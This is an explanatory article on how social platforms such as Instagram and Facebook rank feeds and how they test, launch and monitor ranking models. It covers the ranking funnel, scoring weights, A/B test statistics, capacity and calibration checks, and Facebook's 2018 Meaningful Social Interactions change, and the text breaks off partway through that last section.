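# How social platforms test, launch and vet the models that rank content

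## How a feed is ranked and how a change reaches users

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large pool and puts them in order for a particular person. Recommender systems produce the home feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X. A single app usually contains several, and *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that the systems behind the main feed, sidebar, account suggestions and advertisements may serve different objectives. Each system contains ranking models, which are machine-learning models whose predictions help decide which items a user sees and in what order. Large platforms run many ranking models at once, more than a thousand in Instagram's case, and keep replacing them.

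In the textbook formulation, a function f(u, i) gives the usefulness of item i to user u, and the system recommends the item with the highest value (Castells and Jannach, 2023, *Recommender Systems*). Nobody can observe usefulness directly, so early systems used star ratings instead, and modern services mostly rely on behaviour they can log, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. The function can include the company's profit as well as the user's benefit.

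### One request through the funnel

When a person opens the app, the service may have billions of items to choose from, and running its most accurate model on all of them would take far too long. Platforms therefore use a funnel, a series of stages that each pass on fewer items, so that later stages can use more computation on each one. Engineers also call this cascade ranking, a term used in many papers, including *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025).

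In a 2023 post on its engineering site, Meta described the funnel behind Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover new posts. In the first stage, retrieval, several "sources" each pull hundreds of candidates from the billions of items available. Some sources follow simple rules, such as picking what is trending. Others use a pair of neural networks known as two towers. One network turns the user into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a post, and training pushes a user's numbers close to those of posts the user engages with. Because the two networks work separately, Meta can compute the numbers for posts in advance. When a request arrives, it computes only the user's numbers and looks up the nearest posts. However, the separation prevents the networks from using facts about the user and the post together, such as how often the user has liked the author's posts. Meta's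 engineers describe such facts as usually the most powerful ones.

Early ranking takes the few thousand candidate items from retrieval and keeps the best hundred. It uses a lightweight model trained to predict whether the next model in the funnel would rank an item near the top. Users' behaviour therefore influences its training only indirectly, through that next model.

Late ranking then applies a much heavier network to the remaining hundred posts. For each one, it predicts the probability of several actions, including a click, a like and a tap on "see less". Meta said it could update these models every hour as new data came in.

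After the main ranking, a final set of rules removes or demotes items that other models flag as potentially harmful and prevents two posts by the same author from appearing in a row. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among companies' aims at this stage. Moderation, which removes posts that break the platform's rules from the pool, normally happens before any of these stages.

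A later ranking stage cannot restore an item that retrieval has dropped, so an improvement at one stage may never affect what users see. *PinEqualizer* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, traces new content through the funnel on two parts of the site. On Related Pins, new items got through retrieval about as often as old ones, but the ranking stage put most of them too low for anyone to see. On Search, the losses began at retrieval. A better ranking model would therefore have helped new content much more on Related Pins than on Search.

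The funnel is still standard in 2026. The public dataset in *UniRec* (2026), from the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou, has about fifty records of items at some stage of the funnel for every showing to a user (1.9 billion against 38 million). Some engineers are trying to merge the stages. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes a single system for retrieval and ranking. Since January 2026 it has served every request in three feeds of a large platform, but so far only in the retrieval stage.

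### The scoring formula

The late ranker leaves each post with several probabilities, and a feed needs one order. A scoring formula combines the predictions into a single number. Meta calls its version a value model and gives it roughly as follows:

score = w(click) × P(click) + w(like) × P(like) − w(see less) × P(see less) + …

Each P is a model's prediction, and each w is a weight, which people usually set by hand. An invented example with two posts and two actions shows how much the ranking depends on the weights.

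| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Post A ranks first with equal weights, but raising the comment weight to 15 puts post B well ahead, even though nobody retrained a model and every prediction is the same. The order flips when the comment weight passes 3, where both posts score 0.13, and raising it further to 15 does not change their order again. That further increase may still reorder thousands of others. The effect of a weight depends on which posts are competing, so even the person who sets it cannot tell its effect from the number alone.

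A weight can also mislead because its size depends on the units of the prediction it multiplies. Moehring and colleagues point out that a platform could restate predicted viewing time in seconds instead of minutes, divide the weight by sixty, and leave every ranking unchanged. Comments are rarer than likes, so their predicted probabilities are smaller, and a weight of 15 on comments and 1 on likes does not make comments fifteen times as influential. Moehring and colleagues recommend scaling each weight by how much its prediction typically varies before comparing the weights.

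Meta described two ways to tune the hundreds of adjustable settings in Explore, including weights. One is a live search using Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses the results so far to pick each new setting to try. Engineers choose a goal metric and set how much certain other metrics may get worse, and the method then searches for the best settings within those limits, sometimes for more than a month. The other way uses past experiments to learn how changes in offline metrics translate into changes in live ones, and then searches on recorded data. This search takes hours to set up, but it works only where offline and live metrics are closely correlated.

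In some systems, a neural network produces the final score directly, so there is no visible formula of this kind. People still set numbers by hand, but they assign them to past actions, such as a follow or a like, and the network learns to predict the total. Moehring and colleagues conclude that human-chosen weights ultimately drive every such system. Plain sums are also still in use. Of the four rival methods that *UniRec* tests, three replace the sum with something more elaborate at one stage and keep a fixed-weight sum at the other.

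### From an idea to a launch

Suppose an engineer suspects that the late ranker underestimates how often people comment on long posts, and adds post length to the model's inputs. The engineer's version is a candidate model, and the version that currently serves most users is the baseline model.

In training, the first step, a computer adjusts the candidate model's parameters to minimise a loss function, such as the gap between the predicted chance of a comment and people's logged behaviour. This function measures how accurately the model predicts comments, not whether the feed should produce more of them.

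The engineer then runs an offline test, which uses recorded data and does not affect what users see. The test checks whether the candidate model predicts more accurately than the baseline on records that neither was trained on. It takes few resources and catches many failures. But the recorded data contains reactions only to posts that earlier versions of the system showed, so it is a poor guide to how users would react to a feed with different posts.

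Platforms then try the candidate model on real users in an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the candidate and others keep the baseline. If users could choose their version, the most enthusiastic might pick the new one, and their extra activity would look like an effect of the model. With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance and by the model, and statistics can bound the difference due to chance. This assumes that one user's version does not affect other users. LinkedIn's experiments show how that assumption can fail on a network where people react to one another.

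*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft test changes. Each company was then running more than 20,000 experiments a year, though each counted them in its own way. A test may start with 1% of users and grow to 5% and then 10%. The company gets the first readings on critical metrics within minutes and can abort a test that is going very badly. Even services of that size have too few users to give each experiment a separate group, so each visitor is in tens of experiments at once. About two-thirds of the experiments at the three companies did not improve the metric they were meant to improve, and in well-tuned products such as search engines, 80–90% did not.

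Typical gains are so small that they are hard to detect statistically. Suppose 50.00% of users open the app on a given day with the baseline and 50.05% with the candidate, a relative gain of 0.1%. With 160,000 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (a range built by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100) runs from about −0.30 to +0.40 percentage points, so the candidate could be either helping or harming. With 16 million users in each group, the interval runs from about +0.015 to +0.085 percentage points, which excludes zero.

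A rule of thumb that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, set out gives the same answer in advance. The number of users needed in each group is about

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the metric between users and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from accepting a false alarm in 5% of tests where nothing has changed, and wanting an 80% chance of catching a real effect of size δ. Here σ² is 0.25 and δ is 0.0005, so n is 16 million. A relative gain of 1% would need only 160,000. Because δ is squared, an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many users. Even with a million people in each group, a test on this metric could not reliably detect a relative change below 0.4%.

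The rule usually underestimates how much data an experiment needs, because one person's visits resemble each other. A thousand visits by a hundred people therefore carry less information than a thousand visits by a thousand people. Zhou and colleagues at Apple report an experiment that needed one week by the standard formula but four once they accounted for this resemblance. More users would help, but *Subset Selection for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2025) notes that repeated experiments on large numbers of visitors can make the site worse for them.

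Companies test for small effects because they are worth money. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that failing to notice a true 0.5% fall in revenue would cost a large search engine tens of millions of dollars. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) observes that a business can also do very well from a portfolio of small gains.

The platforms that Kohavi and colleagues describe compute over a thousand metrics for every experiment, so it is usually easy to find one that has improved. Companies therefore agree beforehand on a north-star metric, the top-level outcome by which they judge a launch. This metric has to reflect long-term aims but also move within a test of a week or a few weeks. Few quantities do both, so in practice companies use a proxy metric, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. Kohavi and colleagues favour sessions per user, reasoning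 that people who come back more often probably find the change useful. However, people may also come back out of habit.

Alongside the north star, platforms use guardrail metrics, which a candidate may not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever it gains elsewhere. A guardrail might be the number of reports of abusive posts or the time the app takes to load. The limits that Meta's engineers set for their weight-tuning search have the same role. A guardrail protects only against harms that someone thought to measure, and only if the test is sensitive enough to detect them. A test with too few users can miss a real increase in abuse reports, and *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* warns that such a test can give false confidence that nothing has got worse.

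People usually decide in a launch review whether all users should get the candidate. Moehring and colleagues list their options as keeping the change, reverting it or continuing to experiment. The results often conflict. If comments rise and viewing time falls, for example, someone has to decide how much viewing time to give up for a given gain in comments. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviews 141 studies and finds that companies use results to choose and release features, develop them further and plan the next test. The reviewers and engineers also have their own targets. Many technology companies set each team a few measurable "key results" per quarter or year and may tie pay to them, which gives a team a reason to propose changes that improve those numbers.

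After approval, the company extends the candidate to more and more users until it becomes the new baseline. It may keep a small group of users, called a holdout, on an older or simpler system for a long time to measure the accumulated effect of many launches. Twitter kept a holdout without a personalised feed for years, and Meta kept one without advertisements. Holdouts are a check on the whole process, because gains measured in separate short tests should also appear when the company compares the holdout with other users. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout, however, its feed gets worse and the new system looks better than it is.

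Moehring and colleagues describe changes that reduce daily minutes at first but raise satisfaction over months or years. A team that judges by a two-week test will tend to reject such a change. Comparing the holdout with everyone else later cannot reveal what the company missed, because neither group received the change.

### The optimization stack

The process described so far includes at least four kinds of selection: training selects parameters that fit the logs, the scoring formula selects posts, the A/B test selects among models, and the launch review selects among tested changes. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) offers a way to distinguish such processes. The paper is about designing feeds that build trust across social divides, but it also describes a general four-level "optimization stack".

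| Level | What happens there | In the example of posts A and B |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Staff decide which actions to predict, which data to collect and how to weigh the predictions, often with the help of A/B tests | Someone raises the comment weight from 1 to 15, and a launch review approves it |
| Accuracy optimization | Training fits the models to recorded behaviour | The estimate of a 3% chance of a comment on post B gets closer to the truth |
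| Value optimization | For each request, the system selects the items with the highest scores | Post B appears above post A |
| Strategic behaviour | Users and producers adapt in pursuit of their own goals | Publishers start to write posts that provoke comments |

Ovadya and Thorburn group A/B testing and the choice of weights together at the level of system design. When following a launch, it helps to separate them, because different people may control them and they can favour different outcomes. A company might weight comments heavily in its formula and still reject every candidate that fails to raise viewing time. Over a few years of launches, its feed would drift towards viewing time despite the weight on comments. Creators also influence the ranking in ways that nobody at the company chose. They ask their followers to like a post because they believe that likes will spread it, and the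 models then train on those likes.

The responses a ranking system predicts are different from the broader metrics a platform wants to improve, though discussions of what "the algorithm" optimises often conflate them. Moehring and colleagues describe TikTok's system as having two key metrics, retention and time spent, and as predicting how likely a user is to like, comment on and watch a post. The metrics describe users over days or months, while the predictions concern one person's response to one video. A system can predict those responses very accurately without doing much for retention or time spent. Platforms rely on judgement and experiments to set the weights and make the launch decisions that connect the two.

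A ranking system's stated objective is what the company says its ranking aims at, or what a model's training loss rewards. Its effective objective is what the whole process of training, weighting, testing and approval favours. Anyone outside the company who wants to check the objective needs to know whether it is set by the scoring formula or by launch decisions. If the scoring formula sets it, publishing the weights would mostly reveal it. If launch decisions set it, the published weights show only where those decisions have led so far, and an outsider would also need to know which metrics decide a launch and which decide a team's pay. Moehring and colleagues ask platforms to disclose all of these. When they wrote, in March 2025, none of the platforms disclosed the metrics by which it judged its recommender systems or the teams that build them.

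## Instagram: more than a thousand models in service at once

At the start of 2023, Instagram had on the order of ten models running on graphics processors (GPUs), and its engineers released and monitored them by hand, according to the abstract of a talk at @Scale, Meta's engineering conference series. In May 2025, Meta reported that Instagram had passed a thousand models. The two counts may not be comparable, because Meta does not say whether the later one is also limited to GPU models. As the number grew, Instagram's engineers lost track of their models. Teams kept separate lists of those in production, or no list at all, and had no consistent way to launch a new one safely. Meta then automated much of the launch process, and its engineers describe the checks that a model now has to pass on its way to users.

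### Why the count is so high

Instagram ranks much more than its main feed. Models also determine which comments appear under a post, which notifications count as important and whom to suggest when someone tags a photo. Each of these places is a ranked surface, with separate models for retrieval, early ranking and late ranking, and engineers constantly test changed versions at every stage. Meta does not publish the breakdown, but multiplying, for example, thirty surfaces by three stages and eleven versions per stage gives 990 models.

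Engineers can run some experiments without a new model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper from Meta, that engineers can add a term to the feed's scoring formula through a configuration change, which ships in hours and can be reversed just as quickly. The feed can therefore have many more variants than the number of models suggests. Some of the added terms correct for viewers' habits. A viewer's predicted chance of liking a post partly reflects how often that viewer likes posts in general (the rank correlation between the two is 0.69), so an extra term rewards posts whose predicted chance is above the viewer's usual rate.

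A single request uses only a small fraction of Instagram's more than a thousand models. Opening the feed does not involve the models for notifications or tagging, and if a feed model has several versions in service, the request normally goes to the one for that user's experimental group. A single late-ranking model also predicts many actions, so the feed does not need separate models for likes and comments.

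### When many models answer the same request

Some platforms do run many models in parallel on one request. *GoalRank* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a short-video platform with over half a billion daily users. The platform is not named, but most of the paper's authors work at Kuaishou. Its final stage receives 120 videos and has to fill six places. A simple ranker scores each video separately and takes the top six, which ignores how well the videos go together. Two clips of the same football goal might both score highly but be dull to watch together. Scoring whole lists would solve this, but there are about 2.6 trillion possible ordered lists of six.

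The platform therefore used tens of "generator" models, which together proposed hundreds of lists for each request. Another model, the evaluator, which was trained on user feedback, estimated how users would respond to each list and picked the best in a fraction of a second. At Instagram, people usually choose between experimental versions after comparing them over days or weeks.

Adding generators brought diminishing returns. An offline test on the platform's data measured the hit ratio, which is how well the six chosen videos match what the user watched. Going from 3 generators to 100 raised it from 49% to 56%, while GoalRank, a single larger model trained to produce good lists directly, reached 70%. Zhang and colleagues then ran a live test for at least 14 days, with users split into eight groups of tens of millions each.

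| Change against the existing generators | GoalRank on 30% of traffic, generators on the rest | GoalRank alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.092% | +0.149% |
| Watch time | +0.111% | +0.197% |
| Effective views | +0.836% | +1.212% |
| Likes | +0.228% | +0.227% |
| Comments | +0.506% | +0.802% |

The offline improvement of about a quarter over the best set of generators corresponded to a 0.15% gain in time spent. The two figures measure different things, but someone who saw only the offline result would probably have expected a much larger gain from the launch.

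The platform then launched the mixed version, although GoalRank alone had done better on every metric except likes, where the two were nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the choice, but they mention that business objectives change often and that a single model is harder to adapt when they do. If that was the reason, the platform considered something that none of the five metrics measured.

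### Experiments that share the same users

With each user in tens of experiments at once, a platform has to stop the experiments from distorting each other's results. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) describes the classic solution, which Google built to test almost every change that might affect users' experience, including changes to ranking algorithms. The design sorts a system's adjustable settings into layers. One layer might hold the settings for retrieval and another those for the scoring formula. A user can be in experiments in several layers at once but in only one experiment per layer, since two experiments in the same layer might try to change the same setting. The system assigns users to groups at random, separately for each layer, so a person's group in a retrieval experiment is unrelated to their group in a formula experiment. Both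 groups in the formula experiment then contain the same mix of retrieval versions, apart from chance differences, so the effect of retrieval cancels out when the groups are compared.

*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) distinguishes two problems that can still occur. In a collision, two changes break the product when one user gets both, for example by putting white text on a white background. The company has to make sure no user is in both experiments. In an interaction, nothing visibly breaks, but the effect of one change depends on whether the user also has the other.

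Interactions between changes can badly mislead a launch review. Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day in an app, and each of two changes adds a minute on its own, but together they take a minute away. The company tests each change on 10% of users, so only 1% of users have both. Users with the first change average 60.8 minutes and users without it 60.1, an apparent gain of 0.7 minutes. The second experiment gives the same result. If the company launches both changes on this evidence, average use drops to 59 minutes.

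In a post from when Instagram had about a billion users, its machine-learning engineers report that two experiments interacted very poorly in the first few hours after launch. Both changes were prone to novelty effects, where engagement rises because the feed is different and then drifts back. The engineers had seen such effects take more than a month to level off, longer than many A/B tests last.

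One way to detect an interaction between two changes is to give some users neither, some only the first, some only the second and some both. Chen and colleagues did this for six terms in the feed's formula, comparing the ordinary prediction and the corrected term separately and together. In 11 of the 13 pairs of term and metric they judged, the combination had a better point estimate than either single-term version. Each extra change doubles the number of groups, so ten changes would need 1,024. A platform can therefore check only the few combinations that its engineers suspect of interacting.

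Running so many tests also makes some changes look successful by chance. The Instagram engineers imagine ten colleagues who each start a test every working day, or fifty tests a week. If none of the changes had an effect, and each test had the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about one test a week would still show a significant gain on any given metric. Instagram therefore required teams to repeat a result on larger and larger groups of users before it approved a change.

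The engineers also built a replay tool to reject weak candidates before a live test. It runs a new model or ranking configuration on past data and reports metrics on how the change might affect Instagram as a whole. They wanted to work faster and expose fewer users to bad experiments, and they admit that they built the tool far too late. Like other offline tests, a replay can't measure how people would have reacted to posts they never saw.

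### The registry

When a model malfunctions at night, the engineer on call has to know what it is used for. If the model is an experiment serving a small share of users, the engineer can end it and send those users back to the baseline. If it is the baseline, there may be nothing to switch back to. Before 2025, engineers often had to find the model's owner and ask.

Meta responded with a model registry, a central record of the models in production. Each entry lists a model type, such as "ig_stories_tray_mtml" for the main row of Stories on Instagram. "Mtml" stands for "multi-task multi-label", meaning that the model predicts several actions at once. Each entry also has an importance tier from 0 to 4, based on how serious an incident the model could cause, with 0 the most serious. Meta already used this scale for its other services.

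Instagram's entries also contain the IDs of baseline and holdout models. The ranking system uses these IDs when it runs the funnel, so the registry helps determine which model serves which users. A mistake in an entry could change what people see.

Teams could once declare their own models highly important, which created work for everyone who supported them. To qualify for closer monitoring, a team now has to keep someone on call at all hours and show that its model contributes meaningfully to critical business metrics. A model that mainly protects users from something unpleasant would therefore qualify only if its team also showed a business benefit, or if Meta counted the protection itself as a critical metric. Meta's engineers do not say how they treat such models.

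### From a tested candidate to the new baseline

A model that wins an A/B test on 1% of users may need a hundred times as many machines to serve everyone. Meta divides the launch into estimation, approval, preparation, scale-up and finalisation. Its engineers do not define every step and write mostly about estimation and scale-up.

Estimation means working out how many machines the candidate will need. If a surface receives a million requests a second at its busiest and one copy of the model can handle 2,000, the surface needs 500 copies plus some margin. Measuring what one copy can handle is harder. Engineers used to clone the whole service and send it copies of live requests until it became overloaded, without showing users the results. Because traffic varied through the day, they often sent too much or too little, and a good measurement could take two days.

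Meta now continuously collects and stores requests. A temporary job replays them at different rates to a clone of the experiment and, over several rounds, finds the maximum load the clone can handle within limits on response time and errors. This replay measures how fast a model runs, whereas Instagram's earlier replay tool estimated how a new ranking would change the feed.

Engineers sometimes asked why Meta did not let software add machines as demand rose. The company has a limited supply of machines, so a launch could use them all up halfway through, and rolling it back takes hours.

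Meta used to give machines to whichever team asked first, and nobody could reserve capacity that was about to become free. It then gave each team a quota. It had considered a limit for each engineer, but much of the capacity would have stood idle because engineers don't all experiment at the same time. Some teams let their engineers launch anything that fitted within the quota, while others required that a launch use no more capacity than before. The wider organisation no longer had to rank all the launches against each other, so several could go ahead in parallel with much less paperwork, and part of the decision moved to the teams whose models were up for launch.

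During scale-up, the new model gradually takes over from the old one. In Meta's example of a manual launch, the new service needs 500 copies, but there are not enough spare machines to start them all at once. Engineers start about a fifth of them, move a fifth of the traffic across, shut down a fifth of the old service, use the freed machines for the next fifth and repeat. The launch platform now does this automatically. Engineers also record the change in the registry, which keeps the monitoring up to date. Previously, teams had to set up new alerts themselves, and old models sometimes set off false alarms after being replaced.

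According to Meta, the tools saved engineers more than two days per launch and sharply reduced the serious incidents that launches caused. Instagram went from a few launches a week to more than ten, or over 500 a year if that pace holds. The number could rise further if agents write model changes, which YouTube has begun letting language models do.

### How much a gain may cost

Estimating capacity in advance also lets teams compare a candidate's benefit with its price. Meta's engineers write that doubling costs might be worthwhile for a 1% increase in time spent in the app, but probably not for 0.05%, because the same capacity could fund another project. As a simple rule, a candidate is worth launching if

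g > λ × c

where g is the percentage gain in time spent, c is the added cost as a share of the current cost, and λ is the gain that the company requires for a doubling. For a doubling, c is 1, so Meta's example puts λ somewhere between about 0.05 and 1. The rule assumes that half the extra cost requires half the gain, which Meta does not claim.

In an invented example, one candidate model raises time spent by 0.30% and doubles the cost, while another raises it by 0.20% and adds 5% to the cost. An A/B test that measures only time spent favours the first. With λ at 0.5, however, the first would need a gain of 0.50% and fails, while the second needs only 0.025% and passes. A team that allows no extra capacity would reject both, regardless of their gains.

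The price of computation therefore affects which changes Instagram launches, even if no training loss or scoring formula includes it. If GPUs became cheaper, Instagram could end up with a different feed without anyone changing its goals. The rule also favours changes that need little extra computation. Chen and colleagues say that their new formula terms add essentially nothing to the capacity required, so almost any gain that an experiment can detect would justify adding one, while a larger model would need a gain big enough to justify the extra machines.

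Computing costs influence research as well. *SlimPer* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a late-ranking model for Instagram's Feed and Reels, its short videos. The model can draw on more than 10,000 events from a person's history. Designs borrowed from language models often keep a separate representation of every event at every layer of the network, so memory use grows with the length of the history. SlimPer keeps a fixed-size summary of how well the user and the post match, and refines it at each layer using the full history. It also processes the user's data once per request and reuses the result for every post. Meta has deployed the model in both Feed and Reels and reports more engagement.

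Meta measures the benefit in its example by time spent, but it may use other metrics to decide on a launch. Chen and colleagues report that launching their terms elsewhere at Meta raised sessions and daily active users, which they call core metrics for visits and retention. They write that the feed's weights come from tuning against "a few north-star metrics", which they do not list.

### Calibration, normalized entropy and model stability

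A ranking model can fail while every server is working normally. Meta gives the example of a golf fan who dislikes cooking but is shown cooking posts. The system answered the request, so a measure of successful responses would show no problem. To catch such failures, Instagram tracks two measures of prediction quality. Its engineers refer readers to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) for both measures.

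Calibration compares how often the model expects an action with how often people take it:

calibration = average predicted probability / observed rate

A value of 1 is ideal, and a value of 2 means that the model predicts twice as many likes as people give. Normalized entropy is a measure of how well the model tells the posts people act on from the rest. For N showings of a post to a user, it is

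NE = [−(1/N) Σ (yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ))] / [−(q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q))]

Here pᵢ is the predicted chance of a like at showing i, yᵢ is 1 if the person liked the post and 0 if not, and q is the overall share of showings that led to a like. The numerator is the log loss, an average penalty that is especially large when a model was confident and wrong. The denominator is the same penalty for a model that always predicts q. Lower values are better, and a model that scores 1 does no better than always predicting q.

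Suppose Instagram shows 1,000 posts and people like 50 of them. Close friends wrote 200 of the posts, and people like 30 of those (15%). People like 20 of the other 800 (2.5%).

| Model | Prediction for friends' posts | Prediction for other posts | Calibration | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Gets both groups right | 15% | 2.5% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
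| Doubles the correct predictions | 30% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| Underrates friends' posts | 2.5% | 5.6% | 1.0 | 1.10 |

Calibration alone cannot distinguish the model that underrates friends from the one that gets both groups right, because the first model's errors cancel out. Normalized entropy clearly separates the two.

A model that doubles every predicted chance of a like still puts posts in the right order by that chance. But the scoring formula adds that chance to other predictions, so doubling it has the same effect on the feed as doubling the weight on likes. A calibration fault can therefore change the balance between likes, comments and viewing time without anyone deciding to.

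For monitoring, Meta combines the measures into a yes-or-no value called model stability. Engineers set limits for calibration and normalized entropy based on how they behave when a prediction is healthy. A model's stability is 1 if all its predictions are within both limits and 0 otherwise. This is a strict standard for models with many outputs. If a model made twenty predictions and each stayed within its limits 99% of the time, independently of the others, the model would be stable only 82% of the time. The registry stores the limits, and Meta uses them to set a reliability target for each model and to send alerts. Its engineers report that teams found previously unnoticed faults in their models.

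Prediction quality also matters after launch, because Meta continually trains its recommendation models on new behaviour and sends the updated parameters to its servers. @Scale's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), which covers about 20,000 models across Meta, reports that an update took three to six hours to reach the servers in 2021–2022 and can now take about a minute. For the riskiest updates, which replace a whole model, Meta checks measures such as normalized entropy for tens of minutes, then loads the new version on 10% of servers and waits 15 minutes before continuing. For smaller updates, a model's owners can choose a check of a few minutes, or send changes in real time after basic checks and roll them back quickly if something fails.

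There is no time to run a two-week A/B test on each of these updates. The test compares designs, inputs and training methods, and a candidate's parameters have changed since the test began by the time it becomes the baseline for everyone. If people's behaviour changes and the model gradually comes to favour different posts as a result, the update checks will not detect the shift as long as the model's predictions remain accurate.

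Meta's engineers describe checks on capacity and prediction accuracy, but none for effects on users' wellbeing or on society, either at launch or later. They were writing about infrastructure, and Meta may examine such effects in A/B tests or reviews that they had no reason to describe. But good scores for capacity and accuracy are not evidence that it does. For example, a model that correctly predicts which posts will start a quarrel in the comments is well calibrated, has low normalized entropy and counts as stable. Whether the feed shows more of those posts depends on the scoring formula and on the metrics that decide a launch, such as those in the engagement test for Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions change.

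## Facebook: the Meaningful Social Interactions launch and the engagement test

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) announced that its News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other. Its staff had built the metric for this, Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), in little more than a month. Most of the public evidence about what followed comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021, and from journalists' reporting on them. The documents cover roughly 2017 to 2021, and Facebook has changed its ranking many times since.

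### The launch routine, 2016–2018

By the time of the MSI change, a Facebook engineer with little experience of machine learning could train and deploy a model within days, using an internal platform called FBLearner Flow. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, traces FBLearner Flow to the advertising team, which had cut the time needed to build, train and test a new model from between six and eight weeks to one week. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using the platform and had trained over a million models with it. That total includes models for image recognition, ad targeting and moderation, and many training runs never lead to a launch.

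Krishna Gade, engineering manager for News Feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao how a new model reached users. A team trained the model on FBLearner, then tested it on a small share of users and measured the change in likes, comments, shares and other engagement metrics. Facebook discarded the model if it reduced engagement too much, and otherwise deployed it and kept monitoring it. Hao describes the discard rule in her own words, alongside what she attributes to Gade, and does not say how large a drop was too much. She wrote in 2021 that the process was still the same.

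As a rule, the routine comes to

launch only if ΔE ≥ −t

where ΔE is the change in engagement during the test and t is the loss that the company will tolerate. Engagement works here as a guardrail, and the rule leaves open how Facebook chose among the candidates that passed.

Facebook also monitored engagement after launch. Gade wrote on Twitter that his engineers were notified every few days that likes or comments were down, then looked for the cause and checked whether a model needed retraining. Such alerts miss faults that don't reduce engagement. In 2022 The Verge revealed that a ranking failure had promoted misinformation and violent posts that Facebook meant to demote. The fault lasted six months before employees fixed it, according to *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022).

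Facebook also rejected or altered changes for other reasons. In March 2018 it ended a months-long test in six countries, including Bolivia and Cambodia, that had split the feed in two, one for friends and family and one for companies, celebrities and media outlets. *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* (Vanian, 2018) reports that the company gave user surveys as the reason. According to an internal Facebook memo, public-policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to ranking. Former employees told Mother Jones (2020) that the January 2018 change went through such a review. They said that tests had shown large losses for Breitbart and other conservative publishers, the company's Republican lobbyists objected, and engineers adjusted the code until the losses shifted towards progressive publishers. Mother Jones was one of those publishers, so it had a stake in the story. Facebook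 denies having withheld feed changes because of their effect on any one party, but *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) disputes this, citing internal documents.

### The aim of MSI and its points

Facebook publicly justified the change on the grounds of well-being. Its December 2017 post *Hard Questions* tied health and happiness to the strength of people's relationships. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change a month later, citing research that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

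The documents also give a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. The Wall Street Journal report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. An employee in an internal training video combined the two motives, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

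The News Feed team chose meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted a working version by the end of December. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report from October 2021, Metz describes an internal note about how research could decide the weight of a like against a comment in so short a time. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. The team also drew on experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The points for each kind of feedback therefore partly reflected how well it kept people posting, rather than how meaningful they found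 it.

| Interaction | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

These figures are Metz's, and Hagey and Horwitz agree on most of them but put an RSVP at 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points based on the two people's relationship, by 0.5 if they only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, compared with 1 for a friend's like before any multiplier.

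The documents describe these numbers as the weights of a metric, which Facebook applied to interactions that had taken place. Unlike the weights in a scoring formula, they can be read directly as the relative value of each interaction. An experiment counted as a gain if people wrote one more long comment to a friend, worth 30 points, and gave the same friend 29 fewer likes, worth one point each. Facebook also organised the feed to encourage as much MSI as possible, so the ranking and the test of a ranking change now favoured the same interactions. If the points overvalued quarrels, an A/B test judged on MSI would not have revealed the mistake.

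Facebook repeatedly revised the points. In December 2019 all reaction emojis still had equal weight, although an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar found a "haha" on a serious post insulting. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced that the reaction would be worth zero from about 1 October. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. According to a July 2020 planning document, the team had discussed with communications staff whether zero or 0.5 points for anger would be easier to defend in public.

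### What the tests found and what they could not find

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests of MSI on a subset of users before launch, each at a different strength. She said a significant amount of research had gone into the launch, and that it was no "sea change" because ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

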